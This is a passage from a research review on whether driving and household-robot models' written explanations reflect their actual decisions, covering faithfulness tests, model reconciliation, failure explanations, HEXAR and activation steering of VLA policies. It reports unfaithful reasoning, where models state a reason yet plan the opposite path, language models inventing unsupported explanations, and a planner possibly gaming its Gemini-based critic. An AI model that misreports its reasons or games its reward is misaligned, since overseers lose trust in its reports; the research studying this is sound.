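Alpamayo-1.5's 46 per cent is no better than tossing a coin, and the researchers count the other 84 scenes as contradictions. It would be a serious failure if the endpoint were a fair test, but it probably isn't for small moves within a lane. Alpamayo's coordinates are fixed to the car's position and heading at the moment of planning. "Left" therefore means left of a straight line ahead of the car, which is not the same as left of the lane's centre. On a bend of radius R, a car that stays in its lane for a distance d ends up away from that line by about

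offset = d² / (2R)

At 10 metres per second, a car covers 60 metres in six seconds, and a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres moves it 3.6 metres sideways over that distance. If the road bends right and the car nudges half a metre to the left, it still ends about 3 metres to the right, which counts as a contradiction. NVIDIA also defines an in-lane nudge as temporary, so on a straight road the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end. If most of the texts were about nudges, a model that carried out every nudge could still score close to 50 per cent.

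A fairer test would measure the car's distance from the lane's centre throughout the trajectory. Another would compare the paths for "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene, so that the bend cancels out. The Mistake edit comes close to the second test. It moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, but the study doesn't report the direction.

AutoVLA's text matched its trajectory 93 per cent of the time, yet inserting another scene's decision barely changed the trajectory. The text and trajectory probably both follow from something else, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives. The 7-metre gap also suggests that many of its texts are about turns at junctions, which are much easier to detect from an endpoint.

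### A model that drove without cameras

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, had already looked for such shortcuts. They built about 50,000 examples from the nuPlan recordings, each combining camera images with a text description of the car's speed, past path and navigation goal, which the researchers call priors. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after seeing the path the human driver took. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on these examples with different parts removed. The scores below are for three-second plans, and 100 is the best possible.

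| What the model had | Score on recorded drives | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model without a view of the road did as well as the one that had a view and wrote out its reasoning. Song and colleagues propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and the plan comes mainly from the priors. Reinforcement learning did not restore the connection between the reasoning and the plan. The study also tested the text directly, although Manalu and colleagues say it did not. When the researchers replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one, the score on recorded drives fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

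They also gave the model false data about the car's motion. Adding a sideways speed equal to 10 per cent of the car's forward speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as that speed would have carried the car. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote a correct reason for going one way but planned a path that went the other way.

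The camera-free model's score also reveals a weakness in the benchmark. If a model can plan three seconds ahead without camera images, reasoning has little to improve in most of the scenes. Text may matter more when the car's past motion is a poor guide to what it should do next, and Alpamayo-R1's largest gains did come in difficult scenes. The hypothesis fits AutoVLA and ORION fairly well, but it fits Alpamayo-1.5 less well because changing the meaning of that model's text changed its plan.

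### Pinocchio and the difference between useful and faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Text can be useful without being faithful because writing it gives the network extra steps of computation, and learning to write it may improve how the network represents the scene. A model that benefited only in these ways might drive worse without its text but almost the same if the text's meaning changed.

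The researchers looked for a connection between the two properties in Alpamayo. An annotator compared the model's text from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The training often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's, even in scenes where the text had stayed the same or become worse.

In July 2026 they published a method for training the text directly. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "yield" and "lane keeping", then produces a trajectory. They call the planner faithful in the strict sense if each step depends only on the one before. Changing the decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right" must then produce a right turn, and the images must have no other way to restore the original path.

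Testing this requires changing the text and is hard to build into training, so the researchers use five checks for consistency instead:

1. Does the description fit the images?
2. Does the justification fit the description?
3. Does the decision fit the justification?
4. Does the trajectory fit the decision?
5. Does the trajectory fit the justification?

Each check R gives 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the whole chain is consistent only if the product is 1:

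F = R_1 · R_2 · R_3 · R_4 · R_5

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for strict faithfulness. If each step comes only from the one before, anything in a later step must have passed through all the steps in between. Each pair must therefore agree, and with a perfect judge F is always 1. A single inconsistency therefore shows that a planner is not strictly faithful. Consistency is not sufficient, because a planner can choose its trajectory directly from the images and also write a chain that happens to match. AutoVLA looks like a real example, since its text matches its trajectory but barely influences it.

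The proof assumes that if a step is produced from the previous one, the two will agree in meaning. But a planner that always steered right after writing "left" would depend on its text and still fail the checks. No practical planner could meet the strict definition either, because "turn right" doesn't give the position of the kerb. The images also have to shape the trajectory, so the useful question is how much of the decision depends on the text.

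To turn the checks into a reward, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled pairs of steps as consistent or inconsistent, agreeing with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio, a smaller model, learned from these labels and reached an accuracy of 87 per cent. The planner's reward, apart from a term for correct formatting, is

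reward = −ADE + Σ log c

where c is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to a pair being consistent. A pair with a probability of 0.9 costs the planner about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs it 2.3.

The planner was trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. The table compares it with planners trained with other rewards, all tested on new scenes from Germany and the United States.

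| Reward | ADE, Germany (m) | Consistent chains, Germany | ADE, US (m) | Consistent chains, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.117 | 27.7% | 5.475 | 31.8% |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.169 | 43.4% | 3.745 | 47.4% |
| Judge comparing the text with a reference | 4.282 | 57.5% | 3.800 | 62.4% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4% | 3.858 | 64.8% |

In Germany, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points over the reward for accuracy alone, while ADE rose by about 4 per cent. Consistency was only 4 points higher than with the judge, a reward similar to NVIDIA's reasoning grade. The judge led to better scene descriptions, but the trajectories fitted the text better with Pinocchio. Gemini scored this comparison and had also supplied Pinocchio's labels, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

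Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, then checked whether each planner responded to the hazard in its text, in its trajectory, and in both with the hazard as the stated reason. The Pinocchio planner met the last, strictest standard in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three for Alpamayo-1.5.

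The planner's text responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and its trajectory in 21. Both responded in five scenes, but if the two were unrelated, that would happen in about four by chance, so this is very weak evidence that the reasoning led to the manoeuvre. Editing the planner's text, as Manalu and colleagues did with the other models, would test directly whether it did. Foutter and colleagues trained one comparison planner with a reward based on swapping in other texts. Its consistency in Germany was 43.9 per cent, hardly better than with the reward for accuracy alone, but their main results don't show whether its trajectory came to depend more on its text.

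## Household robots that explain plans and failures

A driving model that generates written explanations can also choose a path directly from camera images, so the explanations may not affect its choice. Some household robots reduce this problem by using a symbolic planner, a program that searches through written facts and rules for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal with the lowest total penalty. Its model of the task lists the starting facts, the goal, what each action requires and changes, and the penalty assigned to it. An engineer can trace any plan back to these entries.

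A household robot's plan can look wrong to someone who understands the task differently. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call it a "soliloquy" when a robot justifies its plan only in terms of its own model. Their alternative, model reconciliation, treats the person's mental model as a second planning model. The robot looks for the fewest corrections to that model that would make its plan look right to the person.

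### Correcting the person's model

The robot needs to explain its plan π if the plan is the cheapest one in the robot's model, M_R, but not in the person's model, M_H:

C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C\*(M_H)

Here C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, or infinity if the plan would not work there, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M_H into a new model M′, and every correction has to agree with M_R. The explanation is complete if

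C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest complete set.

In an invented example, a robot has to carry a cup from the bedroom to the kitchen. The route through the hall is 5 metres long, the one across the patio 8 metres and the one through the living room 12 metres. The robot takes the longest route because the hall door is locked and it can't climb the step on the patio. The person thinks that the hall door is open, that the patio door is locked (it is actually open) and that the robot can climb steps. The person's model differs from the robot's in three places, but the robot can explain its route by correcting only the belief about the hall door, because the person already thinks the patio route is blocked.

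| What the person has learned | Hall | Patio | Living room | Best route to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 m | Blocked | 12 m | Hall |
| The hall door is locked | Blocked | Blocked | 12 m | Living room |
| The patio door is open | Blocked | 8 m | 12 m | Patio |
| The robot can't climb the step | Blocked | Blocked | 12 m | Living room |

The third row shows that the smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns another true fact. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind, the monotonic explanation, which still works whichever of the remaining differences the person discovers later. In the example, it would mention both the hall door and the step.

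Finding the smallest set of corrections is slow because it means planning again after trying each one. In a block-stacking task with 10 differences between the models, the search took between 12 and 127 seconds and found explanations of two or three corrections. In another block-stacking test, the time for one problem rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with 10. No people took part in these tests. The researchers created the "human" model by randomly deleting requirements and effects from the robot's model.

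They also assumed that the robot has the person's model and that the person plans as well as the robot does. A real robot can only estimate what someone thinks. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests basing the estimate on past interactions and notes that the estimate may be empty in the worst case. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) relies more on the person's question. If she asks why the robot didn't use the hall, the planner plans again with "use the hall" as a constraint, and she can compare the two plans.

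The smallest explanation may not be the most useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that there can be several smallest explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Suppose a robot takes the long way because the hall door is locked and a ladder blocks the hall. "There is a ladder in the hall" and "the hall door is locked" are equally short and complete explanations. But someone who hears only about the ladder might move it and then find that the robot still takes the long way.

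### Explaining a fault to the person who has to fix it

Most work on model reconciliation, according to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), has used planning models in which the outcome of every action is certain. Real robots often fail in the middle of a sound plan, and then the nearest person may have to help. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what that person needs to be told. They simulated a one-armed wheeled robot that had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, including that the object was missing, hidden, out of reach or too close to other objects. Combining the six reasons with five objects gave 30 failures, each with one correct remedy.

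The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who had identified everything correctly without help, since they were probably not novices. The other 70 were in five groups of 13 to 15. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without an explanation, then 12 more with the kind of explanation assigned to their group.

| Group | What the explanation contained | Example for a hidden object |
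|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | The failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| 3 | The failed action and its cause | It couldn't find the object because something is hiding it |
| 4 | The last successful action and the failed one | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object |
| 5 | All three | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something is hiding it |

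Das and colleagues measured how much each person's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved between the two stages. People who read the cause improved more at identifying the fault than those who read only about actions (p = 0.014) or got no explanation (p = 0.0012). Since the explanation states the fault, choosing the remedy is a better test. Here the groups that read the cause improved more than the group without explanations (p = 0.007), but the researchers report no significant advantage over the groups that read only about actions.

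They also recommend including the last successful action, but the evidence for that is weaker. All the significant differences they report for it are in comparison with people who received no explanation, so perhaps any explanation would have helped as much. The full explanation helped most with internal faults, such as a failed software module, which nobody could have seen in the pictures. For these faults, group 5 was significantly better than group 1 at identifying both the fault and the remedy.

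The researchers knew the cause of each failure when they wrote these explanations, but a robot has to work it out. Das and colleagues trained a small network to turn the robot's speed, its distances from objects and the status of each action into a sentence like those in group 5. After training on 60 kitchen simulations, ten versions of the network gave exactly the right sentence in an average of about 82 per cent of office cases. The network sometimes described a hidden object as too far away, which could lead a helper to push the object closer without uncovering it.

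In a second study with 41 people, the best version helped them identify faults (p = 0.0005), but its benefit for remedies was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues found no significant difference between the generated and scripted explanations and conclude that the generated ones worked as well, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Das and colleagues had also picked this version for its performance on the same office simulations that the participants saw.

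### What people ask a household robot

Researchers usually concentrate on why-questions, but people may care more about other questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing chores. They collected 1,893 questions that people would want to ask the robot, each rated from 1 to 5 for how important an answer was.

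The largest group of questions, 21.4 per cent, was about details of the task, such as the temperature at which the robot had cooked the food. Why-questions made up 9.8 per cent, and their average importance was 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, had the highest average importance, 4.01. People with little experience of robots asked more about simple facts, while experienced people asked more about potential problems.

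Only a few of the situations showed the robot failing, and people have little reason to ask why a robot folded a shirt correctly. The low rating for why-questions may therefore not apply when a robot fails, for example by stopping in the middle of the kitchen. The study is more useful as a guide to what a robot should record. A robot that doesn't log the cooking temperature can't truthfully answer a question about it, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the right logs may make up an answer.

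People also expect a robot's answers to take a certain form. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people to write the explanations they would expect from one of three robots. Between 64 and 74 per cent of the explanations referred to what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and the share was slightly higher for more human-looking robots. But the researchers counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, so these figures don't show that people believed the robots had minds.

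### When to explain, and how much

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) robots store their data under similar headings. "Beliefs" are facts about the world, "desires" are goals, and "intentions" are plans the program has selected to reach those goals. Each plan has a trigger, conditions under which it applies, and a list of steps, some of which may be smaller plans.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) give the example of a robot whose owner asks it to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table with the cups but drives to the dishwasher first, because the dishwasher door is closed and the robot can't open it while holding anything. The researchers described six situations of this kind to 33 people. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3, which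 would raise an even chance to 77 per cent. The estimate rests on 120 answers, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for each person giving several.

Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Naming only the action scored 1.53, and naming only the overall goal scored 1.59. The best explanation, at 4.38, gave the circumstances that led to the action. Adding an unnecessary step lowered the score to 4.06, and listing many of the robot's current beliefs lowered it to 3.88.

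Wang and colleagues built two algorithms on these results. To detect surprising actions, the robot keeps a list N(a) of the actions that the user expects to follow each action a. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list. A designer can start with obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, and keep separate lists for different users. These lists are a much simpler substitute for the full model of the person that model reconciliation requires.

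The content of the explanation comes from three steps:

1. Collect the conditions attached to the current intention and to the larger intentions that it serves.
2. Go through the remaining actions until one of them changes any of those conditions.
3. Report the conditions and the actions up to that point.

For the dishwasher, the condition is that the door is closed, and the actions are driving there and opening it. The algorithm stops at that point because opening the door changes the condition. The user therefore hears that the dishwasher is closed and that the robot is going to open it, but nothing about loading the cups. (The published formula leaves out the current intention's own conditions. The accompanying text includes them, and the example seems to need them.)

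The program selects its plans by checking these same conditions, so the explanation should be faithful. The test for surprise is cruder because it ignores the situation. Once the robot has explained why it drives to the dishwasher at that point, it will never explain that step again, even if the reason is different next time. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms only in a simulated household, and the people in their survey rated explanations written for the questionnaire.

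### Counterfactual answers from behaviour trees

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of checks and actions that the program runs from left to right. Some branches continue only while each step succeeds, and others try alternatives until one works. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) uses the tree to answer questions of the form "Why A and not B?" In the paper's example, a robot running a memory exercise ends it after a wrong answer instead of repeating the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

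The robot records the result of every step and any change in the data. To answer a question about why B did not happen, the method restores the recorded situation, changes one value at a time and reruns the relevant parts of the tree. It reports the changes that would have led to B. If no single change would have, it tries changing two values together, and so on.

Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one value at the start of a simulation and asking about the first difference in behaviour. The method included the changed value among its reasons in all 687 cases with random trees and all 196 with the memory exercise. That result was almost guaranteed, since the method tries every value that could matter and the researchers gave it the rules that ran the simulation. On a real robot, it would miss any cause that the engineers had left out of those rules. It can also give too many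 explanations, with an average of 9.7 per question and a maximum of 37 for the memory exercise.

A language model could answer the same questions in freer wording, but Love and colleagues point out that its answers aren't guaranteed to match the tree. They cite a user study in which people found generated explanations harder to understand and less trustworthy than ones made from templates.

### HEXAR: five explainers on one robot

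A household robot may combine a planner, a navigation program and several learned parts, and its owner won't know which of them to ask about. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave each part of a wheeled TIAGo robot its own explainer:

- For the task planner, a language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step.
- For navigation, a language model reads the filtered logs.
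- For asking a human for help, a causal model finds what would have led to success, and a language model rewords the answer.
- For speech, a fixed template reports when the robot has run out of time to finish a sentence.
- For recommending pizzas, a method called LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most to the choice.

A selector chooses which explainer answers. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector picks the explainer for the part of the robot involved. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

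The researchers set up 20 situations in a studio apartment, such as a robot that can't drive because it is plugged into its charger. Three versions of each instruction and three questions about each run gave 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received the same information, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and had a language model combine their answers. An explanation counted as accurate if it contained the true cause and nothing false.

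| Method | Found the cause | Included something false | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The combined version usually found the cause but often added a false one. When the robot was on its charger, for example, the explanation correctly included that fact but also included a mistake in the plan that didn't exist. Most of HEXAR's advantage over the combined version therefore came from leaving out irrelevant explainers. HEXAR's advantage over the single language model was clearest for asking a human for help, the skill that had the causal model.

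HEXAR's selector chose correctly in 179 of the 180 cases. In the remaining case, the robot's plan left out a trip to the living room. When asked why the robot hadn't gone there, HEXAR used the navigation explainer, which had no navigation attempt to explain.

The situations were quite favourable to a method that selects one explainer, because the researchers assigned each situation to a single part of the robot. If poor localisation makes the robot miss a person who could have helped, the right answer involves two parts, but this version of HEXAR uses only one explainer. All three methods used the same 14-billion-parameter language model, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. A stronger model might handle the full logs better. Three of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which method had produced them, but the study did not test whether the explanations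 helped anyone.

### From a written plan to a learned arm

When a symbolic planner chooses the route, "the hall door is locked" is an entry that the program used, and an engineer can change it to "open" and see whether the route changes. The explanation doesn't establish that the door is really locked. If the entry came from a camera and a neural network, it can be wrong even though the robot reports it accurately. Uber's log in Tempe was likewise an accurate record of a mistake. At home, the owner can often check the door. Chakraborti and colleagues allow a person who disagrees with a correction to try to change the robot's model instead of her own.

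If a language model writes the explanation, the owner can no longer assume that every statement in it comes from the planner. HEXAR's false claims show that a language model can add unsupported statements even when it is given the right records. It would be safer for the planner or causal model to select the reason and for the language model only to reword it, though someone would still need to check that the rewording added nothing.

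A learned policy that moves the arm is harder to explain, because it may have no written requirements or effects to correct and no behaviour tree to rerun. A robot with a symbolic planner and a learned grasping skill could still explain why it went to the cupboard, and could report that the grasp failed if a separate check detected the failure. However, the plan would not explain why the fingers closed two centimetres to the left of the cup.

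Most of the robots in Wachowiak and colleagues' videos were of this kind. The clips came from public demonstrations in which either a person controlled the robot remotely or a learned policy did, including policies from Google and the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Many of the questions people wrote were therefore about robots to which model reconciliation and behaviour-tree searches may not apply.

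## Reading and changing the internal activity of robot models

A learned arm policy computes many thousands of internal values before each movement, but it has no list of facts that an engineer can look up. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such values represent and how they produce a network's output. Researchers in this field look for meaningful values in a network that has already been trained, whereas CW-Net's engineers chose its concepts in advance. If researchers find a value that seems to mean "slow", they can raise it while the robot works, a technique called activation steering, and check whether the arm slows down.

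In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first method of this kind for VLAs.

### Matching units to words

The VLAs in their study grew out of models trained on images and text, which process their input in a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block with thousands of units, and the block's output is a weighted sum:

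output = a_1 · w_1 + a_2 · w_2 + … + a_m · w_m

Here a_i is the activity of unit i, which depends on the current images and instruction. The unit multiplies w_i, a fixed list of numbers, by this activity and adds the result to the output. Because w_i has the same format as the values used to select the model's next word, researchers can calculate which words would score highest if only that unit contributed, and use those words as its label. The top ten words for one unit in π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, include "slow", "slowest" and "calm", but the highest-scoring word is "soeur", French for "sister".

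Researchers can look for words in VLAs of this type, even though the models output only movements, because the codes for movements are rare entries in the same vocabulary as the words. Häon and colleagues sampled 10 units from each layer of the VLA π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 was trained from. They counted a unit as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. Such units were about equally common in both models, so robot training had not erased the words. Movement codes appeared among the top entries in every layer, most often in the last.

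### Turning up "slow" and "low"

The researchers steer the robot by choosing a group of units associated with suitable words and fixing each unit's activity at a value α, regardless of the camera input. The other units work as usual.

They first tried this in simulation with the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA, on ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They used groups of 10 or 20 units, values of α from 2 to 20, and 10 runs per task. The robot's hand moved 28 per cent farther on average with the "fast" units turned up than with the "slow" ones, and 149 per cent farther in the most extreme setting. Every comparison was statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one setting had almost no effect. These are differences between "fast" and "slow" steering, not differences from an unsteered robot or from steering random units.

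Another test amplified units associated with "up". Amplifying units from the later half of the network had nearly as large an average effect on the hand's movement as amplifying units from all layers (0.086 and 0.098 in the simulator's units), while amplifying those from the earlier half had hardly any (0.007). The paper measures this movement along the Y axis, but later work in LIBERO uses z for height, so it isn't clear that the hand went up.

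The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. The researchers trained the model further on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at a low, medium or high height and putting it in a basket, and on 120 recordings of it moving a toy seal at three speeds. The instructions in the recordings never mentioned height or speed. They increased the activity of six units at a time and compared the results with those from an unsteered model, from increasing the activity of six random units, and from adding the relevant word to the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had 10 runs.

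Turning up the "low" units produced the lowest carrying height, and turning up the "slow" units produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference, perhaps because the model already treated its normal movements as high and fast. Random units also had little effect, and changing the instruction had less effect than steering. Häon and colleagues published these results as box plots, without averages. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the computer recorded what each steered version would have done, so the test doesn't show that a steered robot completes the task slowly.

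The labels also match the units' top words only loosely. Three of the six "slow" units had top words about safety, not speed, and one of the "low" units had "high" as its second-ranked word. The random comparison used one set of six units throughout, and a different set might have changed the movement more.

### Sparse autoencoders

Reading one unit at a time works poorly when a unit responds to several unrelated things. This is common because a network keeps track of more quantities than it has units, so each quantity is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the quantities again. It learns a large set of features, each a fixed pattern across the whole layer, and rewrites the layer's activity x as a sum of a few of them:

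x ≈ z_1 · d_1 + z_2 · d_2 + … + z_m · d_m

Here d_j is the pattern of feature j and z_j is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Training reduces

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ z_j

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a larger λ leaves fewer features on. Many recent versions drop this penalty and simply keep the strongest features, for example the top 64.

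Suppose a layer has only two values and the autoencoder has learned three features, which someone has named "gripper closing" (1, 0), "object in hand" (0.6, 0.8) and "near the shelf" (0, 1). The layer's activity is now (1.28, 1.54). The best match with a single feature is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so the autoencoder assigns "object in hand" a strength of 2 and sets the others to zero. This leaves a remainder of (0.08, −0.06) unexplained. An engineer who looked at the two values separately would see that both were high but not that they belonged together. To halve the feature's strength, the engineer subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the original activity, which gives (0.68, 0.74) and keeps the unexplained remainder.

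The autoencoder learns features but doesn't label them, so someone still has to look at the moments when a feature is strong and decide what those moments have in common.

### Grasping in general, or one recorded grasp

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, did this for OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0. They judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity coincided with a recognisable event or view. One feature in π0.5 became strongly active whenever the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp, and another did so while the robot carried an object to its destination.

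Most features were much narrower. A simple classifier labelled 98 per cent of those in the same layer as memorised, meaning tied to a particular recording or scene. Across four layers, the share was 97 per cent for a model trained on LIBERO and 89 per cent for one trained on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of real robot recordings. For each dataset, the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones. The difference between the datasets is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

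Swann and colleagues also turned up each of the two general features in three tasks, and the effects made sense. With the pre-grasp feature turned up, the robot went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. With the carrying feature turned up, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. This is good evidence that the features work across tasks, although the main results describe example runs, without success counts or a comparison with random features.

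### Present, used and correctly named

Reports on internal features often conflate three claims that each need a different experiment: that the model contains certain information, that the model uses it, and that the researchers have named it correctly.

| Claim | Experiment that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe predicts it from internal values in new recordings | The model may ignore it |
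| The model uses it | Changing the values changes the action more than random changes of the same size do | The values may stand for something else |
| The name is right | The feature follows the named thing in new situations, and changing it has the effect that the name predicts | A different name may fit equally well |

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity q, such as the height of the gripper, from a layer's activity:

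q ≈ v · x + b

Researchers fit v and b to labelled examples without changing the model. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues fitted probes to four VLAs. The probes accounted for 81 to 100 per cent of the variation in the hand's position, but much less of the variation in the movement commands. Some of the models receive the arm's position as an input, so it isn't surprising that a probe can recover it. Similarly, Gagvani and colleagues sorted the autoencoder features of their driving planner into groups that matched the intended route (straight, left or right) in 98.3 per cent of scenes, but the planner receives the route as an input.

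A model can contain information that has little influence on its actions. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, identified the type of instruction from the late layers of five VLAs with over 99 per cent accuracy. When they gave the models empty instructions, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still succeeded 96 per cent of the time on tasks where the scene made the goal clear, compared with 100 per cent with normal instructions. On tasks where the scene did not make the goal clear, its success rate fell from 98 to 12 per cent. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The title of Jiang and colleagues' paper about robots that reach for the usual object, *Encoded but Not in Control*, describes the same problem.

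*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that reading a quantity's current value may not be enough to explain a decision, which often depends on how each possible action would change that value. For example, a probe for the distance to a cup doesn't show whether the model represents that moving left would knock the cup over.

### Removing features and steering with probes

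Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested more directly whether a model uses its features by removing them one at a time. They picked features whose activity changed at key moments in the robot's movement, such as a grasp or a release. Removing one of the top five from OpenVLA reduced its success rate from 68 to 49 per cent on average, while removing a random feature left it at 69 per cent. This shows that OpenVLA depends on these features. But removing them reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on the tasks they were selected for, so they are probably involved in general movement skills.

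The results for π0.5 were more extreme. In the part that generates movements, removing a single highly ranked feature nearly always reduced success from 96 per cent to almost zero. This shows that these features were important but reveals little about what they meant. In the part that processes images and language, removing single features had almost no effect. The model may still use them, since several features may carry the same information.

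Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 with their probes. If the probe reads q and the engineer wants q*, the smallest change that gives the desired reading is

x_new = x + (q* − q) · v / ‖v‖²

They fitted probes to labelled runs of the unsteered robot, then compared this method with Häon and colleagues' word-based units and with a reworded instruction. The table gives the percentage of runs with the desired behaviour, out of 100 runs for the simulated bottle and 50 for each of the others.

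| Desired behaviour | No steering | Reworded instruction | Word-based units | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

These are large effects on a real robot, and the method added only about 1 per cent to the computing time. The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the robot's behaviour, which is why the robot still grasped the mug by its rim in 26 per cent of runs. The perfect scores don't show that the model has a concept of safe objects, because a probe trained on runs that ended with the banana or the fork could have learned some other difference between the runs, such as the direction of the reach.

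### Is the name right?

A feature that detects red lights should respond when a light turns red, and turning it up should cause braking if the planner uses it to stop. Gagvani and colleagues tested both effects. They edited a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian into the image, picked the features that responded most, then turned up each one and measured the change in planned braking. The two effects had the expected relationship in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. An engineer who named a feature "stop for red light" because of its response to the image would often be wrong about what it does.

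Jin and colleagues had a similar result with features in π0.5. Turning up a randomly chosen feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the robot still completed the task in all 30 runs. A feature from their ranked list added 7.2 cm. The random feature's effect was clear enough to justify the name "lift", although the feature wasn't chosen for any connection to height. This is also a reason to compare a steering result with many random features rather than just one set.

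Grant and colleagues recorded the activity inside π0.5 while a physical UR10e arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then copied that activity into the model when the instruction was to stack blocks. The arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. When they copied activity from block stacking into the toy task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs. Random changes of the same size had this effect once in 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. The copied activity therefore represented a movement to a place rather than a goal involving the object, so "put the toy in the bowl" would be the wrong name for it.

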